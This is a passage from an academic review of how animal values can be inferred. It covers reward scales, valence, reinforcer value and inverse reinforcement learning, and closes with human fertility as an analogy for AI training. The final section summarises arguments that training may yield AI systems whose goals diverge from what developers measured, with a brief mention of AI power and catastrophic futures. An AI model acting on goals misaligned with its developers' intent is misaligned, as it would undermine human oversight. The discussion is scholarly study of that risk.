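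Hayden and Niv think neuroscientists may have made the same mistake with the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just behind the eyes where the activity of many neurons rises or falls with the value of the options. In an early study by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded strongly to a reward when the alternative was worse and weakly to the same reward when the alternative was better. An absolute measure of the reward's worth would not change with the alternative. One reply is that neurons have a maximum firing rate, so they adjust to the range of options available, as happiness does in Robson and Samuelson's model. Hayden and Niv think it simpler to suppose that these neurons signal the result of a comparison, in which case they cannot also supply the values being compared.

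Other evidence is more favourable to a common currency. Some studies have found responses that stay more stable when the alternatives change, and some cells in the region track the value of different drinks regardless of their taste. Hayden and Niv reply that most findings show dependence on the alternatives, and that even a stable response could represent something other than value. In one experiment, monkeys saw pictures that signalled 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice, and researchers could tell from the monkeys' brain activity which amount was on offer. But the activity might have represented the four rewards as different things rather than as points on a scale.

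They propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value, they should respond to a new combination of two pictures that each signal 0.1 millilitres much as they respond to one picture that signals 0.2. As of 2021, they knew of no one who had tried this. The rats that valued combined rewards as sums passed something like a behavioural version of the test, which is the best evidence here for a common currency. But rats with enough practice could learn how to respond to a combination without adding anything, so it matters whether they respond correctly the first time they meet it.

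Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn policies directly. In an actor-critic model, the critic estimates how much reward to expect in each situation. When an action turns out better than expected, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 to choose them. It then gets as much juice as it can, but its tendencies don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

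An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn this way. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to choose the punishing one, which had been the right choice in its own pair even though it could only bring punishment. People who had learned the options' absolute values would not have chosen it. But the participants might have learned values relative to each pair, so the experiment is stronger evidence against their having learned absolute values than against their having learned values at all.

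Policy learning also requires an internal scale, because an actor-critic learner needs a reward signal to show whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. It does not need to store a value for every option, so an experimenter who tried to read an animal's ranking of options from its brain might find only its habits.

### Where reward comes from

In a laboratory or a computer program, someone decides what counts as a reward. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that nobody does this for animals in nature. An apple provides a taste, and the animal has to convert that taste into something good or bad. They call this the reward paradox. Natural selection may have built in some of these conversions, but it is hard to see how a fixed conversion from taste to reward could explain why a hamburger is worth less to someone who has just eaten, is nervous about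 an exam or is a vegetarian.

They suggest that animals have a target level, or setpoint, for each of several needs, and that reward is progress towards the setpoints. If an animal lacks x units of food and y units of water, its distance from the setpoints could be

δ = √(x² + y²),

and the reward for an action is the distance before it minus the distance after it. An animal that lacks 3 units of food and 4 of water is at a distance of 5. One unit of food then brings a reward of 0.53 and one unit of water brings 0.76. Both together bring 1.39, which is more than their sum of 1.29, because in this version of the theory relieving one need makes progress on the other count for more. Shizgal and Conover's rats valued combinations at roughly the sum of the parts, but a difference of 8 per cent would be hard to detect in an approximate result.

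Juechems and Summerfield favour the view that an animal keeps track of its needs separately and acts mainly on the greatest, rather than measuring them all in a single currency. To test this, they had people stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, with earnings that depended on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which other researchers associate with a common currency, tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. They admit that the experiment is limited because lions and elephants both ultimately earned people money.

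Setpoints would give an internal scale a natural zero, since an outcome that brings the animal no closer to its targets has a reward of zero. But these rewards would match fitness only if the setpoints, or the weight on each need, changed with circumstances. The winter bird's second unit of food was worth far more at dusk than two hours earlier, but a fixed setpoint of two units would make it equally rewarding at both times. The theory also does not easily explain why animals drink saccharin solution, which contains no nutrients, or keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour.

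### Two accounts of valence

If animals do have a common scale, it may be a scale of feeling. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, reports growing agreement among scientists that valence guides intuitive choice in people and other animals. When people imagine two courses of action, for example, they generally choose the one that feels better to imagine. Carruthers thinks pleasant and unpleasant feelings can be compared in strength but do not lie on a single line with a midpoint where bad feelings turn into good ones, because largely separate brain networks process them.

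Carruthers holds that valence represents adaptive value. Pleasure represents something as good for the organism, and displeasure as bad. This representation is rough and requires no concept of good or bad, much as one can see that one flock is larger than another without counting. Barlassina and Hayward hold instead that valence is a command about experience. A pleasant experience includes the instruction "more of me!" and an unpleasant one includes "less of me!" If they are right, and valence underlies all decisions, animals always act to obtain or end experiences of their own.

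Carruthers argues that valence represents adaptive value. It responds to things that affected ancestors' inclusive fitness, such as food, injury and sickness, and to learned signs of them. He thinks it came to guide learning and choice because it carried this information, and on the main theories of mental representation that is enough for it to represent adaptive value. Barlassina and Hayward would then have to show that valence is also a command. Carruthers sees no need for a command, because an animal that finds an apple tastier than expected can simply raise the value it has stored for apples.

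This is the best support so far for the representational claim, but it covers only the value of particular things. Pleasure in eating an apple would represent that apple's adaptive value, not the animal's overall fitness. The simulated foraging bird's preference for novelty is a problem for the claim. The preference was useful because it compensated for the bird's poor memory, not because it measured how much new actions added to fitness. Valence may likewise have kept its role partly because it distorts adaptive value in helpful ways.

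Carruthers also argues that if valence were a command, it should appear in brain areas that plan actions or maintain goals, but it appears elsewhere, including the orbitofrontal cortex. This argument relies on an interpretation of the orbitofrontal cortex that Hayden and Niv dispute. His other argument is that a gruesome accident attracts people's attention, although the command "less of me!" should make them look away. But Carruthers holds that emotions trigger urges to act independently of their valence, so Barlassina and Hayward could say that one of these urges makes people look.

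### When a feeling would be wrong

If valence represents adaptive value, it can misrepresent that value. Spurrett notes that artificial sweeteners act on receptors whose function is to respond to digestible sugars. An animal that enjoys a drink containing only sweetener and water therefore represents the sweetness as valuable when it has no nutritional value. People who vomit after eating chicken often find chicken disgusting for weeks, and if a virus made them ill, their disgust misrepresents the chicken's value. Expecting a wine to taste good also makes it taste better, without changing its effect on fitness.

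How often valence is wrong depends on what it represents. Carruthers says that natural selection fixed the value of things like food and injury over long periods of evolutionary time. If pleasure in sweetness represents what sweet things were usually worth to an animal's ancestors, enjoying artificial sweetener may not be an error. If valence represents what something will do for the animal now, errors are common, and a starling that finds one of two identical keys more attractive is making one. Valence would be evidence that an animal's values match its fitness only if it represented present value and was usually accurate.

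The strength of a feeling is harder to assess. The unit of an internal scale is arbitrary, so an observer could say only that one feeling was too strong compared with another, as when two identical foods bring different amounts of pleasure. On Barlassina and Hayward's account, even that would not be a misrepresentation, because feelings are commands, which can be harmful to obey but cannot be false.

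### Deriving reinforcer value from fitness

A reinforcer is an event, such as getting food, that makes an animal more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to it. Psychologists usually infer a reinforcer's value from its effect on behaviour, but then using the value to explain that behaviour is circular. Borgstede avoids this problem in *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value* by deriving the value from fitness.

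He assumes that learning leads an animal to maximise reinforcer value, and that behaviour which does this also maximises fitness. Let b be the share of its time that the animal spends on an activity, Π the rate at which this brings food or some other event that affects survival or reproduction, and W the animal's fitness. Here W is the animal's expected number of offspring, weighted by their reproductive value, plus its own chance of surviving to the next period multiplied by its reproductive value then. The reinforcer value of a little more time on the activity is

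r(b) = (∂Π/∂b) · (∂W/∂Π) = ∂W/∂b.

Reinforcer value is the extra fitness an animal gains by spending slightly more time on an activity. Its two factors are how much extra food that time brings and how much that food adds to fitness.

Borgstede applies this to an animal that divides its time between two patches. Food in the first patch is plentiful but poor, while food in the second is scarce but nourishing. In each patch, food arrives at the rate f = ab/(a + b) and adds f/(s + f) to the animal's chance of survival. Food is more plentiful when a is higher and more nourishing when s is lower.

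| | a | s | Share of time by strict matching | Share that maximises survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, poor food | 0.8 | 0.95 | 80% | 58.5% |
| Scarce, nourishing food | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20% | 41.5% |

Strict matching is the rule that animals divide their time in proportion to how often each option rewards them. Real animals often depart from it, and psychologists usually allow for this by adding a bias term and choosing whatever value fits the data. Borgstede's model predicts the bias. An animal that followed strict matching here would gain nearly five times as much survival from an extra moment in the second patch as from one in the first, so it should move some of its time there. At the best division,

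b₁/b₂ = √(s₁/s₂) · (R₁/R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total reinforcer values of the time spent in each patch. The bias is √(0.95/0.1), or about 3.1. An experimenter could in principle measure how each food affects survival and calculate this number before watching the animal choose.

Borgstede simulated 100 such choices with randomly varying food rates. The usual matching equation, fitted to the food rates, explained 89 per cent of the variation in behaviour, while the version with reinforcer values fitted perfectly. But the simulated animals followed his model, so testing it requires real animals.

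The derivation assumes that the same behaviour maximises both reinforcer value and fitness. Many other values would lead to the same behaviour, as the winter bird's extra dread of hawks did, so the derivation does not prove that an animal's values equal marginal fitness. Borgstede does not claim that anything in the brain corresponds to r. His model also leaves out effects on relatives, and it adds up the survival gains from different foods, which cannot be right in general because in rich enough patches the total would exceed 1.

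The starling results are hard to explain with the model. Two keys that deliver the same food affect survival equally, so a bird choosing by marginal fitness should not prefer either one or accept a longer delay because of past hunger. Like McNamara and colleagues, Borgstede discounts results from conditions unlike those in which the animal evolved, and animals in the wild may rarely meet one food only when hungry and another only when full. A fairer test would let the birds use both sources at every level of hunger and measure how each food affects their survival before they choose between them.

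## Reconstructing goals from observed behaviour

Borgstede started from fitness and worked out what an animal ought to value. An observer can also start from what an animal does and ask which values would explain it. Economists, for example, conclude that a shopper prefers apples if she buys them when she could have had pears for the same money. Paul Samuelson (not the Samuelson who modelled evolved tastes) based a theory of consumer choice on such revealed preferences in 1948. Economists who use this method assume that people's choices get them what they want, so they misread a shopper who picks up the wrong bag.

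Biologists can study what captive animals want by measuring how hard they will work to get it. Grafen (2002), in *A state-free optimization model for sequences of behaviour*, discusses an experiment by Cooper and Mason in which mink had to push through weighted doors to reach different activities. The door's weight acts as a price, but Grafen thinks the comparison is loose. A shopper pays for every apple, while a mink pushes the door once per visit however long it stays, and it has no fixed number of pushes to divide among the activities. If a heavier door made a mink visit half as often but stay twice as long, someone counting only its visits would wrongly conclude that it had lost interest.

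In Grafen's model, the animal chooses a repeating sequence of activities, and how long to spend on each, to maximise a quantity that the observer leaves open. In McNamara and Houston's models, the quantity is instead assumed, and the aim is to work out how the animal's behaviour maximises it. Leaving the quantity open would let an observer discover that play matters a great deal to mink without knowing why it helped their ancestors reproduce. Grafen points out that animals in artificial surroundings may maximise something that bears little resemblance to fitness. On many farms, for example, the farmer decides which animals breed.

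### Finding a reward that fits

A reinforcement learning program starts with a reward function and looks for the policy that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the basic theorem in 2000, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on it. A policy π is optimal for a given reward function exactly when, for every state s and every action a,

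Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows π afterwards. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

In a simple example, a mouse has only two places to be, a burrow and a field. At each step it can stay or move to the other. It always goes to the field and stays there. If the reward depends only on where the mouse ends up, the observer can conclude from the theorem only that the field is at least as rewarding as the burrow. The rewards could be 1 for the field and 0 for the burrow, or 50 and −100.

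The rewards could also both be 0. Every course of action then has the same total reward, so whatever the mouse does is optimal. A constant reward fits any policy in any environment, so no further observation can rule it out. Ng and Russell therefore suggested choosing, from the rewards that fit, those under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This excludes the constant reward, but the choice reflects the observer's taste in explanations and is not evidence about the mouse.

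### Different rewards, same choices

Much less trivial differences can also be invisible. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from a result that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Give each state s any number φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γφ(s′) − φ(s).

Engineers call this potential shaping, and it never changes which policies are optimal. For the mouse, let γ be 1/2, φ(burrow) be 4 and φ(field) be 0.

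| Move | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the burrow | 0 | −2 |
| Burrow to field | 1 | −3 |
| Field to burrow | 0 | 2 |
| Stay in the field | 1 | 1 |

Under R′, the second scale, setting out has the lowest reward and coming home has the highest. In each place, the move with the higher immediate reward is the opposite of what it was under R. But the mouse should still go to the field and stay there, because waiting a step or going home for a step lowers its total by 1 on either scale. From the burrow, going at once brings a total of 2 under R and −2 under R′, while waiting one step first brings 1 and −3. From the field, staying for good brings 2 on either scale, while going home for one step and then returning brings 1.

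The totals behave this way because each place's φ cancels along the route. Arriving in a place adds γφ, and leaving it one step later subtracts φ, discounted by a factor of γ. Only the starting place's φ remains, and it is the same for every route. This is true however the places connect, so two optimal mice with these two scales would behave identically in any maze.

If R were the mouse's gains in fitness, R′ would be an internal scale that ranked single events differently but served fitness just as well. Shaping can also shift the zero point, because adding a constant c to every reward is the same as setting φ to −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. The behaviour of an agent that has finished learning therefore cannot show where the boundary between good and bad lies.

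### Watching in many environments

Amin and Singh argue that some of the remaining ambiguity comes only from how the reward is written down, such as the choice of unit and zero, and that the rest comes from observing the agent in too few environments. The ambiguity about the winter bird's extra dread of hawks is of the second kind, because the dread would change the bird's choices if hawks became more or less dangerous.

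They show how an experimenter with complete control over the environment could remove the second kind. She first offers the agent choices between pairs of places until she knows which it finds most and least rewarding. Suppose the mouse likes the field best and the burrow least. To measure how much it values a hedge, she lets it choose between staying there and taking a gamble that sends it permanently either to the burrow, with probability α, or to the field. If the mouse gambles whenever α is below 0.4 and stays whenever it is above 0.4, the hedge is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 for the burrow to 1 for the field. Each trial halves the range of possible values, so ten trials fix the number to within about a thousandth.

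Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They tried many methods that used a single maze, and even the best had an error of more than 5. An agent that always takes the shortest path to its favourite square may pass through a second rewarding square on the way, so the experimenter cannot tell from one maze whether it cares about the second. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent chooses the second square when it is 4 steps away and the favourite is 11, the experimenter also learns something about how much more the agent likes the favourite.

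*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) pursues the same idea to learn rewards that carry over to new tasks. Both approaches can greatly reduce the ambiguity, but Amin and Singh assume that rewards depend only on the agent's location. This excludes scales like the mouse's second one, which rewards the same field differently depending on where the mouse came from. They also assume that the agent behaves optimally in every new maze from the start, whereas a real mouse would first have to learn the layout.

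### What mistakes reveal

An animal that sometimes errs can reveal more about its scale than one that never does. An optimal mouse shows only which action is best. Suppose instead that the mouse chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(−β × loss),

where the loss is the total reward it gives up by not taking the best action, and β measures how reliably it chooses. The loss resembles McNamara and Houston's canonical cost, except that it uses the animal's own scale instead of fitness. With β at 1, a mouse in the burrow that would lose 1 by staying goes to the field 73 per cent of the time. If the field were twice as rewarding, it would go 88 per cent of the time.

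Skalse and colleagues prove that choices of this kind determine the reward function except for two kinds of change, if the observer knows β and has unlimited data. Potential shaping is one, since it leaves every loss unchanged. The other redistributes reward among the possible results of an action without changing their average. For example, the simulated agent that got 1.0 or 0.5 for a meal, depending on whether it became thirsty, would have made the same choices if it had got 0.55 every time.

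This second ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. If the climate dried out and the agent became thirsty after half its meals, the first reward function would make a meal worth 0.75 on average, and the second would still make it worth 0.55. Skalse and colleagues show that when rewards can depend on the results of actions, an observer who learns a reward function in one environment may know almost nothing about what it implies for actions that have different consequences in another.

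Other kinds of data help more. If people compare short pieces of experience and their mistakes all follow the same regular pattern, their answers completely determine the reward function, except for events that cannot happen. Someone considering the mouse's two scales could ask whether going home from the field was better or worse than staying there. But a mouse can only answer by choosing a move, and that choice includes everything that follows from it.

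### A maximiser, a minimiser and a fixed rule

All these results assume that the agent pursues its rewards well, or fails to in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by its reward function and its planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes the agent's biases, its forgetfulness and its false beliefs. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it. At least four combinations of the two fit the behaviour of the mouse that goes to the field and stays there.

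| What the planner does | What the reward function is |
|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | 1 for the field, 0 for the burrow |
| Minimises total reward | −1 for the field, 0 for the burrow |
| Goes to the field, whatever the rewards are | 0 everywhere, or anything else |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the mouse does in each situation, 0 for anything else |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching the mouse in more mazes would not help. Someone who mistook the minimiser for a maximiser and tried to give the mouse what it wanted would give it as little reward as possible under its actual reward function.

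Scientists often choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well by taking the simplest, a practice called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Any pair that fits the behaviour also contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The fixed rule with a reward of 0 takes hardly any more code than the policy, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be. Turning a maximiser of R into a minimiser of −R takes only two minus signs, so one cannot choose between them by simplicity either.

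They also argue that a sensible account of a human being would be more complicated than these degenerate ones. It would have to state, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. This part of their case is a conjecture, and it is weaker for simple agents. If an animal had a short list of likes and a short search procedure, the true account could be as simple as the fixed rule, and simplicity would do little to help us choose between them.

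If the scale measures feeling, describing a mouse as a maximiser of R implies that it enjoys the field, whereas describing it as a minimiser of −R implies that it suffers there. For a thermostat, the two descriptions seem to be different labels for the same machine.

### Assumptions and evidence beyond behaviour

The traditional answer is to assume that people are rational, as revealed preference does, or rational apart from random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is often an acceptable approximation, but note that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. Random errors do not explain why some people make the same mistake every time. Owain Evans and colleagues instead built particular biases into the planner, such as looking only a few steps ahead, and inferred those biases together with the person's preferences. This works if the observer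 has the right list of biases.

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that no one could have learned them from observation alone. Such assumptions are a reasonable basis for judging other people, but a much worse one for judging an animal as different from us as a worm.

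Evidence about the mechanism behind the behaviour can also help to identify goals. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She would do this if she wanted the money and trusted the odds, but also if she wanted to flatter Bob by letting him win and had concluded from his confidence that he held the better hand. In this situation, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, one could read her code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when her chances were good or bad.

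The code settles the matter only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. A brain has no such labels, and the dispute over what neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex represent shows how hard it is to supply them. One could also watch Alice play when she knew Bob's cards. This would control what she believes, leaving fewer explanations for what she does.

### Worms on a temperature gradient

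The nematode worm *C. elegans* associates temperature with food. If it grows up well fed at 20°C and is then placed on a plate with warmer and colder ends, it moves towards 20°C. If it has been starved at 20°C, it moves away from that temperature. Many strategies would produce this behaviour. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) set out to discover which one the worms use.

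They put between 80 and 150 worms at a time in the middle of a plate without food, and tracked them for an hour. The temperature ran from 14 to 20°C on some plates, from 17 to 23°C on others and from 20 to 26°C on the rest. A worm cannot know where on the plate it is, so they described its state by the temperature it felt and how fast that temperature was changing. They assumed that a worm left to itself would carry on in roughly the same direction, and that steering away from this drift had a cost. The best policy then moves the worm from state s to state s′ with a probability proportional to

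P(s′|s) · exp v(s′),

where P is the probability under drift alone and v is the reward the worm can expect from then on, minus the cost of steering. If drift alone would take worms into two states equally often, but they enter one of them twice as often as the other, that state's value is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. Yamaguchi and colleagues also assumed that similar states have similar values.

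For fed worms, the most valuable state was a steady 20°C. They favoured warming in colder places and cooling in warmer ones, so they steered by the rate of change. They also tended to travel along lines of constant temperature, even away from 20°C. Starved worms also followed these lines, but for them 20°C had a lower value than nearby temperatures, and they did not use the rate of change to escape it. Worms without the AFD neurons, a pair that senses temperature, headed for the cold and also ignored the rate of change. Worms without another type of neuron, AWC, behaved normally.

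The description of the fed worms' strategy is convincing. A model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted their movements better than one with temperature alone, and simulated worms that followed the inferred values gathered near 20°C. Neither pattern of movement appeared in any of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. However, the method captured only the worms' gradual turns, not their sharp ones.

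Yamaguchi and colleagues go further and claim to have identified which states are pleasant and unpleasant for the worm, but the data cannot show this. If another observer took P to be the way the worms actually move, a constant v would fit perfectly and the inferred reward would be the same everywhere. She would conclude that worms are simply built to move this way, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's fixed rule. Her account conflicts with the physical claim that a crawling animal tends to keep its direction, which is plausible but comes from outside the inference.

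### Values inferred from other values

Even if the worm does find 20°C rewarding, it may do so only because it expects food there. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that inverse reinforcement learning tends to miss this distinction. When Miriam gets a flu vaccine, the method may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, although she wants it only because she wants to avoid the flu. He writes the value of an outcome o as

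V(o) = r(o) + the total difference o makes to the expected value of other outcomes,

where r(o) is its value for its own sake. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and not having it 0, and she believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. Vaccination is then worth 3 to her even if r is 0.

An observer who knows some of a person's values and beliefs can therefore work out others, including values the person has never had occasion to act on. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom. This knowledge also helps the observer interpret behaviour. If we know that Ben hates anchovies and see him take a tin of them from a shelf, we can infer that he probably mistook it for tuna.

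Reasoning from goals to actions is safer than reasoning from actions to goals. If Miriam wants to avoid the flu and trusts the vaccine, she has a reason to get it. But if we know only that she got it, she may have wanted to avoid the flu, or her employer may have required it. Reasoning from goals to actions still has to start from some values and beliefs, so it reduces the ambiguity without removing it.

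The chain of reasons we attribute to an animal can only extend as far as the animal's own understanding. We can explain a bird's interest in a berry bush by its interest in berries if it has learned that the bush bears them, but we can explain its interest in mating by an interest in having descendants only if it knows that mating produces them. An observer who extended the chain to fitness would be attributing a biologist's model of the world to the bird.

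### Predicting what an agent will do next

An observer may be able to predict behaviour without knowing the true reward function. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far such prediction is possible when conditions change. They assume that the agent maximises a known utility and has learned the true effects of its actions in the old conditions.

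Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Of its patients, 40 per cent have a certain blood pressure, and among these, treatment A always works and treatment B works half the time. Doctors then give everyone a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. An observer still cannot rule out either choice, because no one has seen how the other 60 per cent respond at that blood pressure, and the system could believe anything about them. It could expect A to succeed in anything from 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and B in anything from 20 to 80 per cent, so the difference between them could be anywhere from −40 to 80 percentage points. By their formula, the observer could rule out B only if more than two thirds of the patients had already had that blood pressure.

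Bellot and colleagues then suppose that the system has its own goal, related but not identical to the outcome the observer measures. A biologist who can measure an animal's fitness but not its internal scale is in the same position. If the system counts at least 90 per cent of the measured successes as good, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82.

With only this assumption, the observer could never rule out either treatment, however common that blood pressure had been, because the system might count all the failures as good too. If she also knew that it counted at most 10 per cent of failures as good, she could rule out B once about 74 per cent of the patients had already had that blood pressure. Similarly, if we know only that an animal likes most of what helps it reproduce, we can predict little about what it will do somewhere new. We also need to know how much it likes things that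 do not help, such as artificial sweetener.

Bellot and colleagues prove that when an agent knows part of its world has changed, but neither the agent nor the observer has any information about how, no amount of earlier behaviour lets the observer rule out any action the agent might take.

### Assuming that the animal maximises fitness

An evolutionary biologist might reply that selection shaped animals' behaviour, so she can assume that it serves fitness in the conditions where it evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a version of this idea that treats human biases as the best use of limited brains in ancestral environments. They think this approach would be extremely difficult to carry out, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is "certainly not the case".

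Selection acts on what an animal does. A mouse that maximises R, one that minimises −R, one with the shaped scale and one with a fixed rule all go to the field. If their brains need the same resources to build and run, they leave the same number of offspring. We therefore can't tell which mouse we are watching just from knowing that selection produced its behaviour.

An observer who assumes that an animal judges outcomes by their effect on its fitness can still learn a good deal from its behaviour, though not what it values. For example, the inference that winter fat makes predation more likely was a conclusion about the dangers birds face, since what they value was already assumed.

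We can test the assumption on the simulated foraging bird, which we know valued novelty far more than worms. An observer who assumed that it wanted worms would predict its behaviour fairly well, but she would probably also wrongly conclude that it remembered where it had just eaten. That mistake would keep her from noticing that she was wrong about what the bird valued.

A different environment would expose both mistakes. If worms kept appearing in one square, a bird that wanted worms would learn to stay there and eat, while this bird would keep leaving. But an observer who kept her assumption would say the bird was making an error in unnatural conditions, as McNamara and colleagues say of hungry animals that fail to gamble.

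Variety in the ancestral environment helps a little, in the same way as Amin and Singh's collection of mazes. It could have let selection remove birds that dreaded hawks too much, but not birds with a shaped scale, because those behave optimally in every winter.

The assumption becomes informative about values when the observer has independent evidence about the rest of the animal's mind. Suppose she first tests the foraging bird's memory and finds that it does not take into account where it last ate. She can then ask, as Singh and colleagues did, which rewards would lead a bird with that limitation to find the most worms, and predict that it finds novelty rewarding. Rewards on other scales would still fit, but she would have learned something about the bird's own values that she had not assumed.

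## Human fertility and the comparison with AI training

An animal can hardly want descendants if it doesn't know that mating produces them. People do know, and for more than a century many have known how natural selection works, so someone who wanted to maximise her fitness could at least try, but few people do. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide were having about 2.3 children each, compared with 3.3 in 1990. More than half of countries were below 2.1, the level at which a population with low mortality replaces itself. South Korea's rate was about 0.75, and if it stayed there, each generation would be little more than a third as large as the one before.

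These averages don't show by themselves that anyone is acting against their own fitness. If every type of person in a country halves its family size, each type's share of the next generation stays the same, and a couple with two children is still above average where the average is 1.5. To show that people are acting against their fitness, we would have to compare the families they have with the larger ones they could have raised.

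### Smaller families and later generations

A small family could still be the fitter choice if it gave each child such a good start that the parents ended up with more grandchildren. The advantage would have to be large. Four children who have two each produce eight grandchildren, so a couple with two children would need each of them to have four just to match that.

In *Does Observed Fertility Maximize Fitness among New Mexican Men?* (1995), Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues used data on about 7,000 men in Albuquerque to test whether small families maximise the number of grandchildren. Men from larger families had less education and lower incomes, so parents did face a trade-off between how many children they had and how well those children did. But it was not strong enough for small families to produce the most grandchildren.

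Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) followed a Swedish group for longer, studying about 14,000 people born in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. People who had fewer children had descendants who were more successful socially and economically, and the benefit was greatest when the family was already well off. But these descendants did not have more children. The number of children someone had strongly predicted how many descendants they had in later generations, so having a small family reduced long-term fitness.

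Both studies cover only a few generations in prosperous places. Wealth might protect a family's descendants in a famine or war that comes once in several centuries, as camels protect Kenyan households in a drought. But if a family with four children leaves twice as many great-grandchildren as a family with two, the smaller family's descendants would have to be twice as likely to survive the disaster to be equally numerous afterwards. That is possible, but neither study gives a reason to expect it.

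Goodman and colleagues think parents have fewer children because it is expensive to raise children who can compete socially and economically. On this view, people care about both how many children they have and how well those children do. In many pre-industrial societies richer people had more surviving children, so concern for status could have served fitness quite well. The behavioural claim may therefore have been roughly true of people in the past, though it was false in Uppsala.

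### Executing adaptations

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in the early 1990s that organisms execute adaptations and do not pursue fitness. An adaptation is a mechanism that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce, and it keeps working the same way even when it no longer helps. For example, couples still enjoy sex when they use contraception.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, took up this view in essays such as *Thou Art Godshatter*. He argues that a creature that cared only about fitness is possible in principle. Like Samuelson and Swinkels's well-informed animal, it would not need a separate liking for food. It would not need curiosity either, if it knew that investigating things had benefited its ancestors. A grandmother who cared only about fitness would look after her grandchildren until she used more resources than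 she contributed, and would then kill herself.

In Yudkowsky's account, selection did not produce pure fitness maximisers because our ancestors' brains already learned from rewards by the time they began to reason about distant consequences. Using reason to get those rewards required a much smaller change than rebuilding the mind around a single goal. Our ancestors also lacked the knowledge a pure fitness maximiser would need, since biologists have understood many causes of reproductive success, such as the benefits of returning favours, for only a few decades.

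Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. People have always understood what grandchildren are, and a desire for as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have been a good approximation to fitness. Many people do want grandchildren, but they often want comfort, status, company or interesting work more. A man who cared only about leaving descendants would donate sperm to every clinic that would take it, and few men do.

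### From evolution to AI training

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that its behaviour scores better on some measure. They want the finished system to care about what the measure stands for. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a debate between two writers on AI, sets out why human evolution might be a warning. Natural selection is the only process known to have created general intelligence. It selected for fitness, but the humans it produced do not try to maximise their fitness. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

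The modest form of the argument is that a process that selects for X need not produce a mind that wants X. Any animal is an example, since a starling has no concept of fitness. The stronger form is that a mind may fail to want X even when it fully understands X and knows that selection for X produced it. Humans are the only known example of this, which is why the evidence on family size matters to people who work on AI.

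In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares distinguishes two claims that readers often conflate. The first is that people regularly give up some fitness for other things they value, which the Uppsala study supports. The second is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. No study of families can establish the second claim, because it also depends on how much power the AI has and how far conditions move from those its developers trained it in.

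It is also unclear which part of evolution AI training resembles. Natural selection shapes the rewards that a brain learns from, whereas training adjusts the network that does the thinking, so training may be more like a person's learning than like natural selection. Natural selection would then correspond to the researchers who choose the measure. Even on this comparison, people don't entirely want what their brains reward. Many refuse to try a drug they expect to be intensely pleasurable, because they don't want to become someone who cares mainly about the drug. But the gap between what people want and what their brains reward may be much smaller than the gap between what they want and fitness.

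### Humans as an evolutionary success

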